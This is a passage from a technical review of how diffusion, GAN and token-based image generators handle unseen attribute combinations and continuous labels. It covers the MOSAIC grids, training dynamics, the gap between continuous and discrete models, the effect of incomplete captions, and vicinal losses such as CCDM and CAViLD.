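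Jeong and colleagues withheld whole diagonals of these ten-by-ten grids. A diagonal contains ten combinations, one from each row and column, so withholding one diagonal removes one partner from every value. They withheld 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals, which left coverage of 100%, 90%, 70%, 50% or 20%. At each coverage level, the dataset had 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images in total, so density ranged from 100 images per combination (10,000 over the full grid) to 5,000 (100,000 over 20 combinations).

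The models had about 90 million weights, worked on compressed versions of 128 × 128 images, and used no guidance. An image passed only if separately trained classifiers assigned it both requested labels.

On combinations from the training set, accuracy was high for colour binding and spatial relations at every dataset size. It was lower for counting, but improved as images were added. On unseen combinations, accuracy fell in all three tasks as Jeong and colleagues withheld more diagonals. It fell least for colour binding, more for counting and most for spatial relations. The main results are for a transformer, but a U-Net showed the same pattern, with a steep drop once more than half of the grid was missing.

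With eight diagonals withheld, each value has two partners left. The 20 remaining combinations are one more than the minimum of 19 that an additive model needs, and they connect every value to every other. An additive model would therefore have enough information to fill in the other 80, but nothing pushed the diffusion models to learn that additive structure from so few pairings.

With half of the grid withheld and 100,000 training images, the errors in colour binding were mostly between similar colours, with purple shifting towards red or blue. In counting, the models usually drew one object too many or too few. In spatial relations, the wrong answers were scattered over the ten directions without a clear pattern. The near misses in colour and counting suggest that the models had learned those attributes but applied them imprecisely, while the spatial errors give no sign of this.

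In the Visual Generative Lab, by contrast, position was among the easiest attributes to recombine, and a position label there refers to a fixed place on the canvas. In MOSAIC the brown sphere can be anywhere, so a direction such as "216° from the brown sphere" does not pick out a region until the model has placed that sphere, which resembles the difference between labels that control their own block of pixels and labels that do not. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the models improved only modestly when Jeong and colleagues fixed the brown sphere at the centre and confined the second sphere to set sectors. Once about half of the grid was missing, the same change also made the colours less accurate, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

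Other remedies did not remove the decline either. Accuracy on unseen combinations levelled off with longer training. Freezing a label encoder that already separated the values helped the U-Net only slightly. Replacing simple category labels with a frozen text encoder helped the transformer more, but accuracy still fell as more combinations were held out.

### Pairs of realistic objects

Jeong and colleagues repeated the test with ten kinds of everyday object, including a bicycle, a dog, a laptop and a bed, and put two in each scene. The camera distance varied, and objects often hid parts of each other. Accuracy stayed high on pairs from the training set but fell quickly on unseen pairs as more diagonals were left out of training. The model often drew only one object or the wrong second object.

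The first diagonal they withheld contains the pairs of identical objects, such as two laptops. Without it, no training image shows two objects of the same kind. A request for two laptops then requires a kind of scene absent from the training data, as well as a new pairing, so it is understandable that the model draws only one. Results with a single diagonal withheld may therefore overstate how hard it is to combine two different objects.

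### Counting that worsens during training

Jeong and colleagues also trained models on a single label at a time, with every value present, to see how many images each task needs. Models trained on 2,000 or more images scored above 90% on colour binding and spatial relations. Counting was nearly perfect with 2,000 images, dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000, and recovered at 100,000.

The model scores well when trained on few images because it memorises them. Jeong and colleagues classed a generated image as memorised if its pixel distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With 2,000 training images, nearly all outputs met this criterion, and a copied image has the correct number of spheres. With 10,000, the model can no longer copy everything and has not yet learned to generate the correct number of spheres.

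At these middling sizes, accuracy also rises and then falls within a single training run. In a U-Net trained on 10,000 images, it was highest after about 2,000 steps and then declined until training ended at 20,000. The transformer showed the same early peak at 10,000 images. The images stayed sharp and the training loss kept falling, but the model drew too few objects more and more often. Scenes with many objects failed first. Even at the best point of the run, the model drew one object correctly every time and ten objects only 44% of the time. Models with 40 million and 200 million weights behaved in the same way, and additional losses that trained the label encoder to keep the ten counts apart did not prevent the decline. (Counting accuracy also fell as training continued when Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned the released model Stable Diffusion 3.)

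The total number of images mattered more than how evenly they were spread over the labels. In the skewed version of the largest dataset, 22,550 images showed one object and 3,000 showed ten, yet accuracy recovered at 100,000 images with or without the skew. This result is evidence only about mild imbalance, since even the rarest count had 3,000 examples.

A simpler layout did help. Jeong and colleagues divided the scene into ten sectors and filled them in a fixed order, so that three objects always occupied the first three sectors. In a version with cars on varied backgrounds, this raised accuracy from 70.0% to 99.2% with 10,000 images, and from 87.2% to 99.8% with 100,000. The fixed order makes the task much easier because the model only has to learn which counts fill each sector. The Visual Generative Lab's counting models also did best with a regular layout.

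### Why extra images helped in one study and not in the other

Both studies find that accuracy on unseen combinations rises as training covers more combinations. They disagree on whether adding images per combination also raises it. Jeong and colleagues found that it did in all three tasks, though not by enough to make up for missing combinations, whereas Sethi and colleagues found no consistent gain. Because the two set-ups differ in several ways, comparing them doesn't show why the results disagree.

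| | Visual Generative Lab, colour and shape | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 4 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
| Scene | One centred object of fixed size | Two objects, or up to ten, at varying positions |
| Training images | 5,000–15,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Images per seen combination | 208–1,875 | 100–5,000 |
| Length of training | 1,000 passes over the data | 20,000 steps, longer for counting |
| Image format | 64 × 64 pixels, uncompressed | 128 × 128 pixels, compressed |
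| Scoring | Fixed rules | Trained classifiers |

The most likely cause of the disagreement is that images of the same combination vary more in MOSAIC than in the Visual Generative Lab's colour and shape data. In the Lab's data, every red square has the same size and position, and the images differ only in background and slight noise. After 200 images, another thousand adds almost nothing. In MOSAIC, the objects' positions vary, so each new image adds another arrangement. The densities in the two studies overlap, so a difference in density alone would not explain the disagreement.

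Repeated training on the same images may also contribute. Sethi and colleagues passed over each dataset the same number of times. In MOSAIC, the number of steps was fixed, at 2,048 images per step, so each image was used about 4,100 times in a dataset of 10,000 and about 410 times in a dataset of 100,000. Memorisation fell as the datasets grew, and a model that copies less of its training set may recombine labels more readily. Jeong and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which should remove some of this effect.

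In counting, accuracy on seen combinations also rose, so part of the gain on unseen combinations reflects better counting in general. General improvement does not explain the gain on unseen combinations in colour binding or spatial relations, where accuracy on seen combinations was already high with 10,000 images.

The effect of compression is harder to assess. In the single-value tests, the Visual Generative Lab's latent models mostly extrapolated worse than its pixel models, but Sethi and colleagues did not run their coverage experiment on compressed images. In MOSAIC, classifiers correctly identified nearly 100% of the labels from images that had only been compressed and restored, so compression did not destroy the labels. MOSAIC's models also received counts and directions as unrelated categories, so nothing in the input indicated that seven lies between six and eight. That probably makes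 recombination harder, but it would not by itself make extra images more useful.

The scoring methods have different weaknesses. The rules mark merged objects as failures, as the results for shape and count show. The classifier for directions has to choose one of ten ranges even if the sphere lies in a gap between two of them, so it may count some misplaced spheres as correct. Neither weakness depends on the number of training images, so scoring is an unlikely source of the disagreement.

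Kang and colleagues simulated videos of four objects drawn from a set of eight, which gives 70 possible combinations, and held out 10 of them for testing. As the training set grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of physically implausible videos generated for the held-out combinations fell from 67% to 10%. The larger training sets also contained more of the other 60 combinations, so the improvement reflects greater variety as well as more data, though it is sometimes read as evidence for the amount of data alone.

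## Effects of the training objective, label detail and training time

Most of the experiments so far score a model once, after training. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) scored a diffusion model throughout training to see when it first generates combinations missing from its training data. Later studies, including the comparison of model families by Farid and colleagues, use the same design.

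### Why the ability can appear suddenly

Each training image shows one object, which is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The model receives these attributes as three binary digits. It trains on 5,000 images from four of the eight combinations: the large red circle, the large blue circle, the large red triangle and the small red circle. Three of the other four, such as the small blue circle, differ from the nearest training combination in one factor, and the small blue triangle differs in two.

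After about four passes over the data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. Its colours leaned heavily towards red until about the tenth pass, because three of the four training combinations are red. Blue objects that differed from training in one factor appeared around the twentieth pass. The small blue triangle appeared abruptly around the fortieth.

Okawa and colleagues attribute the abruptness to how errors combine. A combination is correct only if every factor is correct, so when errors are independent, accuracy on the combination is the product of the accuracies on its factors.

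| Accuracy on each part | Three parts | Six parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

As accuracy on each part improves from 0.70 to 0.95, accuracy on a three-part combination rises from 0.34 to 0.86, so steady progress on the parts can look like a sudden new ability.

They also give a toy model of the timing. Suppose a combination needs $n$ separate abilities, and at each training step the model has a probability $p$ of acquiring each one it still lacks. The probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

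$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, this probability passes one half after 14 steps for one ability, 31 steps for three and 53 steps for ten. The number of steps grows only logarithmically with the number of abilities, so a model that trains for long enough should eventually manage quite complex combinations. However, the toy model assumes that a model never loses an ability. This assumption fails for the counting models of Jeong and colleagues, which got worse as training went on.

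The product rule also explains only part of the original result. For the small blue triangle, colour accuracy stayed low until late in training, which kept the product low. If shape and size are always right and colour is right 10% of the time, the average of the three accuracies is 0.7, but their product is 0.1. The late jump in the product therefore mostly follows a late jump in colour accuracy, and the rule doesn't explain why the model learned colour last.

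### Rare values need more training

Only one of the four training combinations was blue, and the model took longer to learn to draw blue in combinations further from the training data. Similarly, in a dataset of face photographs with more women than men, the model learned to draw men later than women, and the delay was longer for combinations further from those in training. A developer who stops training when the model fits the training combinations may therefore stop before the model can use the rare values in new combinations.

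Okawa and colleagues also varied how many images of one training combination the model saw, from none to 300. The model needed only about ten large blue circles to quickly learn to change colour. It needed more large red triangles to learn to change shape, with a fairly sharp threshold. In both cases, it needed more of these images to generate unseen combinations than seen ones.

In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) also found a threshold, using images of two overlapping shapes. They started with 1,000 images of each of 54 combinations and made single values progressively rarer. They then steered the trained model towards the rare value by adding an optimised vector to its internal activations. Steering success rose rapidly once the number of images passed a low threshold, which was about the same for different values. Ordinary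 text prompts lost accuracy much sooner as the data got worse.

More training does not fix every failure on unseen combinations. In another experiment by Okawa and colleagues, the only small objects in the training data were blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. The four training combinations would have been enough for a model with the additive form described earlier, so the network failed to find a solution that the data allowed. The failure fits the requirement of Gaudi and colleagues that every training combination have a neighbour differing in one attribute, because the small blue triangle had none. Further training on large blue triangles did not correct the error, and further training on small circles made the model forget what it had learned.

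### What decides which factor comes first

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tested whether models learn a factor faster when it changes the image more. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. When they increased the contrast between red and blue, the models learned colour in fewer steps. Increasing the difference between large and small circles likewise sped up the learning of size. The training loss would lead one to expect this, since a label that changes many pixels reduces the error more.

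Early in training, the models produced one of the training combinations when asked for the unseen one. A request for a small blue circle gave a small red one if size had the stronger effect, or a large blue one if colour did. Later in training, the output turned, often sharply, towards the right combination.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, derived this order from a simpler problem. They replaced the image generator with a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. Each training group lies along its own axis, at distance $\mu_k$ from the origin and with spread $\sigma_k$. The test point combines the centres of all $s$ groups. In a network with one layer and small starting weights, the output along axis $k$ after training time $t$ is approximately

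$$\mu_k\left(1-e^{-a_k t}\right), \qquad a_k = \sigma_k^2 + \frac{\mu_k^2}{s}$$

With two groups at distances 1 and 2 and a spread of 0.05, the rates $a_k$ are 0.50 and 2.00, so the network learns the factor with the larger effect four times as fast. Greater variety within a group also speeds up learning, through $\sigma_k$.

Networks with more layers may not approach an unseen combination steadily. In a two-layer network, the weights that link one factor to another grow at first and may happen to move the output towards the unseen combination. As the network learns the strongest factor, it suppresses those links, and the output turns back towards a training group before approaching the target. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a diffusion model that drew coloured circles, where the error on the unseen combination fell, rose and fell again. A test early in training can therefore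 overstate how well a model handles the combination, and a test during the rise can suggest failure in a model that would succeed with more training.

A model may also be able to draw a combination before a normal request produces it. Park and colleagues compared normal requests with exaggerating the colour value in the label and with adding a colour direction to the network's activations. Both alternatives worked from about 6,000 training steps in all five runs, while normal requests worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never in others. Classifier-free guidance, which also exaggerates the effect of a condition, helped only after the same turning point. With photographs of faces, where training included no women in hats, changing the activations produced them after about 500,000 steps, but normal requests still failed after two million. Some failures on unseen combinations therefore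 occur because the model has not connected the label to something it can already draw.

Models take even longer to learn larger structures. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, studied data generated by simple grammars, in which small units combine into larger ones. The amount of data needed to learn a rule grew as a power of the distance between the parts it links. Models trained on a medium-sized dataset therefore produced output that was consistent over short stretches but not as a whole. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that the consistent stretches also lengthen with more training time and data in diffusion models trained on web text and on ImageNet photographs.

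### Continuous and discrete outputs

All these models predict continuous numbers, such as the noise in each pixel. Other image generators predict discrete tokens, much as a language model predicts words. Farid and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for unseen combinations by comparing four designs that differ in a few choices.

The first choice is the tokeniser, a separate network that compresses an image into a grid of vectors for the generator. A continuous tokeniser keeps these vectors, while a discrete one replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook, and uses that entry's position in the list as the token. The second choice is masking, in which the generator learns by filling in hidden parts of the grid. The third is what the generator predicts and how the loss scores the prediction.

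| Model | Learns by filling in hidden parts | Predicts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | No | Continuous values | Denoising error |
| MAR | Yes | Continuous values | Denoising error at each position |
| GIVT | Yes | A mixture of Gaussians over continuous values | Likelihood |
| MaskGIT | Yes | One token from the codebook | Classification error |

The models trained on 6,000 images with the same shapes, colours and sizes that Okawa and colleagues used, again covering four of the eight combinations. DiT, a diffusion transformer, reached about the same final accuracy on unseen combinations with either tokeniser, but with the discrete one the ability appeared more abruptly and depended more on the learning rate. MAR also uses masking and it generalised, so masking does not explain MaskGIT's failure. GIVT, which predicts continuous values instead of classifying tokens, generalised far better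 than MaskGIT. Going from GIVT to MAR brought a smaller gain, so the change to continuous values mattered most.

For that last comparison, Farid and colleagues had to change both the network's input and its output, because each loss works only with its own kind of data. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of continuous outputs from that of continuous inputs.

MaskGIT also fills in the grid over several rounds, starting with the tokens it is most confident about. To check whether this order caused the problem, they trained another pair of models that generate one position at a time in a fixed order. One predicts tokens and the other predicts a mixture of Gaussians. The table gives the percentage of images with all three factors right.

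| Model | Seen combinations | One factor from training | Two factors from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| MaskGIT | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| One position at a time, continuous | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |
| One position at a time, discrete | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |

Choosing all three factors at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so a score of 0.7% means that MaskGIT almost always generated a different combination from the one requested. The continuous model also did better than the discrete one in the second pair, but it still got more than half of the hardest requests wrong.

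MaskGIT failed on the two-factor combination at every learning rate, depth, batch size and training length that Farid and colleagues tried. Filling in tokens in random order lowered its average on unseen combinations from 39.5% to 28.8%.

The result held on 3D Shapes scenes, where DiT scored 100% on every group of combinations. MaskGIT scored 94% to 97% on the groups it trained on and 30% on the most distant one. Training covered 190 of the 240 combinations, and the diffusion models of Sethi and colleagues had little trouble at similar coverage. DiT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on sparser data. Videos of colliding objects showed the same gap between the two families.

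A more realistic test used continuous and discrete versions of a driving-video model, Orbis, trained without right turns by day or left turns by night. The models were conditioned only on the opening frames. A generated clip counted as correct if the most similar real clip showed the intended combination. The continuous model was correct for 47% and 43% of clips, and the discrete model for 18% and 14%, where chance is about 17%. But the discrete model's videos were also much less realistic on the combinations it had trained on (a Fréchet video distance of 2,321 against 730, where lower is better), so part of the gap may reflect a weaker model overall.

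Farid and colleagues can only guess at the mechanism. The classification loss treats tokens as unrelated categories, so it penalises the token for a slightly different red as much as the token for blue. A continuous loss penalises the slightly different red less, which may help the network represent colour, shape and size separately.

### Coarse and missing labels

In the main comparison, the label stated the exact hue and size of each object. Farid and colleagues then trained DiT with three less informative kinds of label. One replaced exact values with two categories, such as "red" for a range of reds. Another kept exact values but left out each factor with a probability of 10%. The third did both. At test time, the label always included every factor.

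When the labels gave exact values, accuracy rose evenly on all combinations. When they gave only categories, the results were less stable and some requests failed. When they left out factors, several unseen combinations failed outright, and results were worst when the labels had both defects. In failed requests, the model typically generated a similar object from training, such as a large red triangle when asked for a large blue one.

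Independently omitting each of three factors 10% of the time leaves about 27% of labels incomplete ($1-0.9^3$). The blanking used for classifier-free guidance instead removes the whole condition at once, so it never leaves a partial label.

When a label leaves out a feature, the network has to infer from the images which feature belongs to which word. Suppose every triangle in the training data is red, while circles are red or blue. If the triangles are always labelled "red triangle", the network can learn from the circles that "red" controls the colour. If they are labelled only "triangle", it learns to produce red from the word "triangle". A request for a blue triangle then gives it conflicting instructions about colour.

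Park and colleagues hid the word "red" in a growing share of the labels for red triangles. The more often they hid it, the longer the model took to learn the unseen blue triangle. The colour it drew shifted from blue through purple to red, and when the word was always hidden, it drew only red triangles. With the word hidden in half the labels, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps when given a normal request, but all five succeeded after about 1,000 steps when the request exaggerated the colour. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that when the training captions never mentioned a factor, the model did not separate it from the others, and workarounds such as steering could not control it reliably.

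Text prompts have both defects, because words are coarse and captions leave things out. Farid and colleagues replaced the numerical labels with sentences, which they passed through CLIP, a widely used text encoder.

| DiT's training labels | Seen combinations | One factor from training | Two factors from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Full sentences | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
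| Sentences with some factors left out | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |

Full sentences also lowered accuracy by 23 points on the combinations from training, so much of the drop on unseen combinations is unrelated to recombination. Leaving factors out had a clearer effect. It hardly changed accuracy on seen combinations but lowered accuracy on the most distant unseen one from 48.4% to 1.6%.

Caption quality matters in larger models too. In *Moving Alphabet*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-video models with 800 million weights on clips of one to three moving letters, and corrupted the captions by known amounts. A single letter can have 99,840 combinations of identity, font, colour, size and rotation, so with 150,000 videos in the standard training set, nearly every test scene with two or three letters is a new combination. Models trained on corrupted captions needed up to two to four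 times as much compute to match the loss of models trained on correct ones. Wrong statements did more harm than missing ones. Further training on a small set of correct captions recovered at most 55% of the lost image accuracy in moderately corrupted cases, and guidance also helped only in part.

Missing captions appear to do less damage here than in Farid's experiment, but the two experiments measure different things. In the alphabet videos, each letter's attributes vary independently, so the network can learn from other clips what an omitted word refers to. In the shapes data, the missing word was often the only evidence that colour and shape are separate.

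### A partial repair for discrete models

MaskGIT generates images faster than DiT, which gives developers a reason to keep it. Farid and colleagues therefore added a second, continuous loss to its training, based on a method called a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The procedure picks some blocks of the image as context and others as targets. A small extra network takes MaskGIT's internal activations for the context and predicts its activations for the targets, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of MaskGIT, and no gradient flows through them. Otherwise the network could reduce the loss by making its activations easy to predict and useless. The total is

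$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MaskGIT}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}}$$

MaskGIT still outputs tokens, but part of its training now rewards near misses.

On the shapes, the extra loss clearly raised accuracy on unseen combinations, but not to the level of the continuous models. On the videos, the best accuracy for the two-factor combination ranged from 26% with the loss on one layer to 56% with it on three. These figures are probably optimistic, because they are the highest values reached on the same combination used to choose the layers.

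Farid and colleagues found the real photograph most similar to each generated face and checked whether it had the requested attributes. The extra loss raised the share that did from 21% to 31%, compared with 27% for DiT. With only 100 generated faces per model, differences of this size could be chance. The drop in FID on the unseen combination, from 162 to 121, is firmer evidence that the loss helps, and brings it close to DiT's 119.

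The repaired model also kept its factors more separate internally. Switching off the neurons most important for colour lowered accuracy by 38 points on combinations that differed in colour and by 5 points on those that differed in shape. Switching off the shape neurons lowered it by 41 points for shape and 6 for colour. In plain MaskGIT, every drop was between 14 and 18 points.

### How far small experiments support general claims

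The shapes experiments have eight combinations, and only one is two factors away from the training data. DiT's 96.9% and MaskGIT's 0.7% in the hardest test therefore each come from a single object, the small blue triangle. Results also depend on which combinations are used for training. When Okawa and colleagues repeated their experiments with mirrored training sets, for example starting from a different corner of the grid, the model confused circles and triangles in two of the four versions and got everything right in the other two. They compare such models to laboratory mice, which are useful for forming hypotheses but can't settle how larger systems behave.

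Jeong and colleagues also object that studies of this kind use one object and continuously varying attributes, so the training data cover the space of attributes more densely than real captions do. Their own results support this concern. DiT and the MOSAIC models both predict continuous values, and each trained on close to the minimum number of combinations that an additive model needs (4 of 8 for the shapes, and 20 of 100 in the sparsest MOSAIC grid). DiT almost always drew the missing shapes correctly, whereas the MOSAIC models did worst on their sparsest grid. This may be partly because DiT's labels gave exact hues and sizes, while the MOSAIC models received unrelated categories.

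The narrower claims are better supported. Farid and colleagues found the gap between continuous and discrete outputs in shapes, rendered scenes and videos, under two ways of generating tokens. The size of the gap in large released systems is unknown, because they tested few discrete designs and trained none at that scale. They also tested the language model Llama-3.2 on card puzzles that combine two rules it had been trained on only separately. It solved 12.3% when it reasoned in continuous activations and 4.9% when it reasoned in words. This is weak evidence about training objectives, because the experiment changed how the model reasons but left its word-by-word objective largely in place.

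The harm from incomplete labels has broader support, because several groups have found it in experiments and its cause is clear. It should be worst when two attributes nearly always occur together and captions mention only one of them. For example, Park and colleagues note that captions rarely say strawberries are red, and an image generator they tested drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

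## Sharing training examples between neighbouring labels

Even when a continuous label such as an age or an angle is exact and complete, almost no single value has enough images. The usual remedy is to train each label on images from neighbouring labels as well. This assumes that a small change in the label barely changes how the images look. Researchers call a training loss that does this a vicinal loss, from the Latin for neighbour.

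### One training step

GANs were the first image generators to use this idea. In 2020 Ding, Wang and colleagues introduced *CcGAN*, a continuous conditional GAN that they present as the first model for generating images from a continuous label. If a label has only two real images, a GAN's discriminator can memorise both, and the generator then learns little from its feedback. For each label, CcGAN's discriminator instead uses all the real images whose labels fall within a window around it. CcGAN also uses a small network to turn the numeric label into a vector.

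*CCDM* (Ding, Wang et al., 2024) extends the loss to diffusion models. One training step of this continuous conditional diffusion model works as follows.

1. Draw a label $y_j$ from the list of distinct labels in the training set.
2. Add a small Gaussian perturbation $\delta$, which gives a target label $y = y_j + \delta$.
3. Pick at random a training image $x_i$ whose own label $y_i$ lies within a radius $\kappa$ of $y$.
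4. Add noise to $x_i$, give the network the noised image $x_t$ and the target label $y$, and train it to recover $x_i$.

The loss is therefore an average over labels, perturbations, noise and times of

$$\mathbf{1}\{|y_j+\delta-y_i|\le\kappa\}\;\big\|\hat{x}_\theta(x_t,t,\,y_j+\delta)-x_i\big\|^2$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A photograph of a 41-year-old can thus serve as a training example for age 40.3. Because the first step draws from the distinct labels, a rare age comes up as often as a common one. The perturbation makes the network train on values that never occur in the data.

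The network learns to generate the mixture of images in the window, not just those with the exact label. With a radius of two years, a request for a 30-year-old gives faces aged 28 to 32. If the training set has many more 32-year-olds than 28-year-olds, the average age shifts upwards. At either end of the label range, all the neighbours lie on one side, so the average always shifts inwards.

### Hard and soft windows

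CCDM uses a hard window, in which every image within the radius counts equally and the rest not at all. A soft window gives each image a weight that falls with the distance between labels:

$$w = e^{-\nu (y_i-y)^2}, \qquad \nu = 1/\kappa^2$$

An image whose label is $\kappa$ from the target gets a weight of 0.37, and one at $2\kappa$ gets 0.02. CcGAN drops weights below 0.001, so its soft window extends to about $2.6\kappa$, compared with $\kappa$ for a hard window. Because distant images get little weight, if labels are evenly spread, the soft window uses the equivalent of only about 25% more examples than the hard one, and their average distance from the target is about 13% greater.

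CcGAN worked better with soft windows, while in CCDM the hard window kept images closer to the requested label. Since the soft window at a given $\kappa$ is also wider, this difference may be partly due to width. Unlike most diffusion models, CCDM predicts the clean image instead of the noise. When Ding and colleagues combined noise prediction with a fast sampler, the images often had the wrong label.

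### How wide the window should be

A wide window causes bias because it brings in images that belong to other labels, while a narrow one causes variance because it leaves few images. The appendix of *Efficient Covariance-Aware Vicinal Latent Diffusion for Continuous Conditional Image Generation*, the October 2026 paper that introduced the model CAViLD, expresses this trade-off as a bound.

For a fixed network, let $R(y)$ be the true average loss on images with label $y$. The window estimates $R(y)$ by averaging the loss over its $N$ examples. Suppose that $R$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of label. Each example then contributes an error of at most $L\kappa$, and so does their average. Suppose also that the loss on a single image has variance at most $\sigma^2$. The average of $N$ independent examples then has variance at most $\sigma^2/N$. The expected squared error is the squared bias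 plus the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R(y)-R(y))^2\big]\;\le\; L^2\kappa^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

If there are $\rho$ examples per unit of label, the window holds $N = 2\kappa\rho$ of them. Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives the best radius:

$$\kappa=\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{4L^2\rho}\right)^{1/3}$$

With $L=\sigma=1$ and 10,000 examples on a label that runs from 0 to 1, the best radius is 0.029, the window holds 585 examples, and the bound is 0.0026. Where examples are eight times sparser, the best radius doubles to 0.058, the window holds 146 examples, and the bound rises to 0.010.

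Neither of the simplest rules gives the smallest bound. Keeping the radius at 0.029 in the sparse region would leave 73 examples in the window and give a bound of 0.015. Widening the window until it again held 585 examples would require a radius of 0.23 and give a bound of 0.056. The bound therefore supports only moderate widening in sparse regions. It limits the error in the estimated loss, not in the finished image, and nobody knows $L$ for real photographs.

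A theoretical paper, *VE-cGAN*, analyses sharing between nearby labels in conditional GANs and shows that it turns the task into training a collection of unconditional GANs, one for each neighbourhood of labels.

### Windows that follow the data

CcGAN and CCDM use one radius for the whole label range. *Imbalance-Robust and Sampling-Efficient Continuous Conditional GANs via Adaptive Vicinity and Auxiliary Regularization* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that one radius cannot suit unbalanced data, because a window wide enough for rare labels takes in far too many images around common ones. The paper's model, CcGAN-AVAR, fixes the minimum number of images in a window, $N_{AV}$, and lets the radius vary. Each window starts with zero width and repeatedly expands to the nearest label outside it until it holds at least $N_{AV}$ images.

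Suppose the target age is 33.4, $N_{AV}$ is 30, and the training set has 10 images of age 32, 12 of age 33 and 15 of age 34. The window first adds ages 33 and 34, for a total of 27 images, and then age 32, for a total of 37. The radius is the distance to the furthest label included, here 1.4 years. The soft version weights images by distance, giving 0.92 to age 33, 0.83 to age 34, 0.37 to age 32, and 0.27 to age 35, which is outside the radius. A hybrid version uses the same weights but drops everything beyond the radius.

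Ding and colleagues choose $N_{AV}$ by starting from the average number of images per pair of adjacent labels. For the face dataset UTKFace this average is about 480, and they used 400. For Steering Angle, a set of road images labelled with the car's steering angle, the average is about 13, but many pairs have only about two images, so they raised the minimum to 20. Moderate values worked best in their tests, which is consistent with the bound.

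CcGAN-AVAR also changes the discriminator, which now predicts each image's label and estimates how much more likely the image is under the real distribution than under the generated one. Both outputs add terms to the generator's loss, so the windows account for only part of CcGAN-AVAR's gains over CcGAN.

CcGAN-AVAR surpassed CCDM, which samples slowly and uses a form of diffusion that its own developers came to consider outdated. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) responded with iCCDM in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Quantitatively Controllable Image Generation*. iCCDM combines adaptive windows with a newer formulation of diffusion, in which the amount of noise added to each pixel depends on the label.

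CAViLD builds on iCCDM and mainly reduces the compute needed for sampling. It first trains a network that compresses images, then trains the diffusion model on the compressed versions. Both stages use adaptive hard windows. The diffusion model learns to match a neighbour's image to the target label, as in CCDM, while the compression network receives each image with its true label, so its window only changes how often images from sparse regions appear in training.

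### Image quality, label error and sampling cost

The CAViLD paper compares all these models on the UTKFace, Steering Angle and RC-49 (rotated chairs) datasets. It measures image quality by sliding FID (SFID), which computes the Fréchet distance separately in intervals along the label range and averages the results. Label error is the average gap between the requested number and the number a trained network predicts from the image. Lower is better for both. The table gives the results on UTKFace at 256 × 256 pixels.

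| Model | Type | Window | SFID | Label error (years) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CcGAN | GAN | Fixed | 0.347 | 6.0 | 581 |
| CcGAN-AVAR | GAN | Adaptive | 0.196 | 5.8 | 609 |
| CCDM | Diffusion | Fixed | 0.268 | 7.6 | 0.30 |
| iCCDM | Diffusion | Adaptive | 0.218 | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| CAViLD | Diffusion | Adaptive | 0.196 | 5.8 | 24 |

Among both GANs and diffusion models, those with adaptive windows gave better images and followed the label more closely. Moving from GANs to diffusion had a less consistent effect, as CCDM's faces were more realistic than CcGAN's but further from the requested age. The models' label errors were similar, perhaps because exact age is hard to judge from a face, so the network that measures them adds errors of its own.

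The next table shows the three models with adaptive windows on the other datasets.

| Model | RC-49 (64 × 64): SFID | Label error | Steering Angle (256 × 256): SFID | Label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CcGAN-AVAR | 0.042 | 1.3° | 0.683 | 5.0° |
| iCCDM | 0.049 | 0.8° | 0.582 | 4.7° |
| CAViLD | 0.048 | 1.1° | 0.371 | 3.5° |

On RC-49, where the labels are dense and the images simple, the three models perform about equally. On the sparser and more varied road images, CAViLD does clearly better on both measures, though its images for a given angle vary less than those of CcGAN-AVAR. The models with fixed windows follow the steering angle much less accurately, with label errors of 8.4° for CcGAN and 23.1° for CCDM.

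The comparison also includes large text-to-image models that were fine-tuned on the same data and receive the numeric label as text. Their label errors on the road images ranged from 16° to 28°. On RC-49, the open model FLUX.1 had an error of 12.8°, about ten times that of CcGAN-AVAR. Sethi and colleagues likewise found that a model lost the order of sizes when it received them as sentences.

A GAN needs one network evaluation per image, while a diffusion model needs one per sampling step, and classifier-free guidance doubles that number. CAViLD avoids the doubling by building guidance into the training target. A slowly updated copy of the network computes the difference between predictions with and without the label, and the model learns to include this difference in its own predictions. CAViLD then trains the model to cover two sampling steps in one, and repeats this until few steps remain.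 The table shows the effect on Steering Angle at 64 × 64 pixels.

| Sampler | Network evaluations | SFID | Label error | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 64 | 0.257 | 5.5° | 23 |
| Guidance built in | 32 | 0.272 | 4.0° | 45 |
| Steps merged | 8 | 0.369 | 4.0° | 140 |
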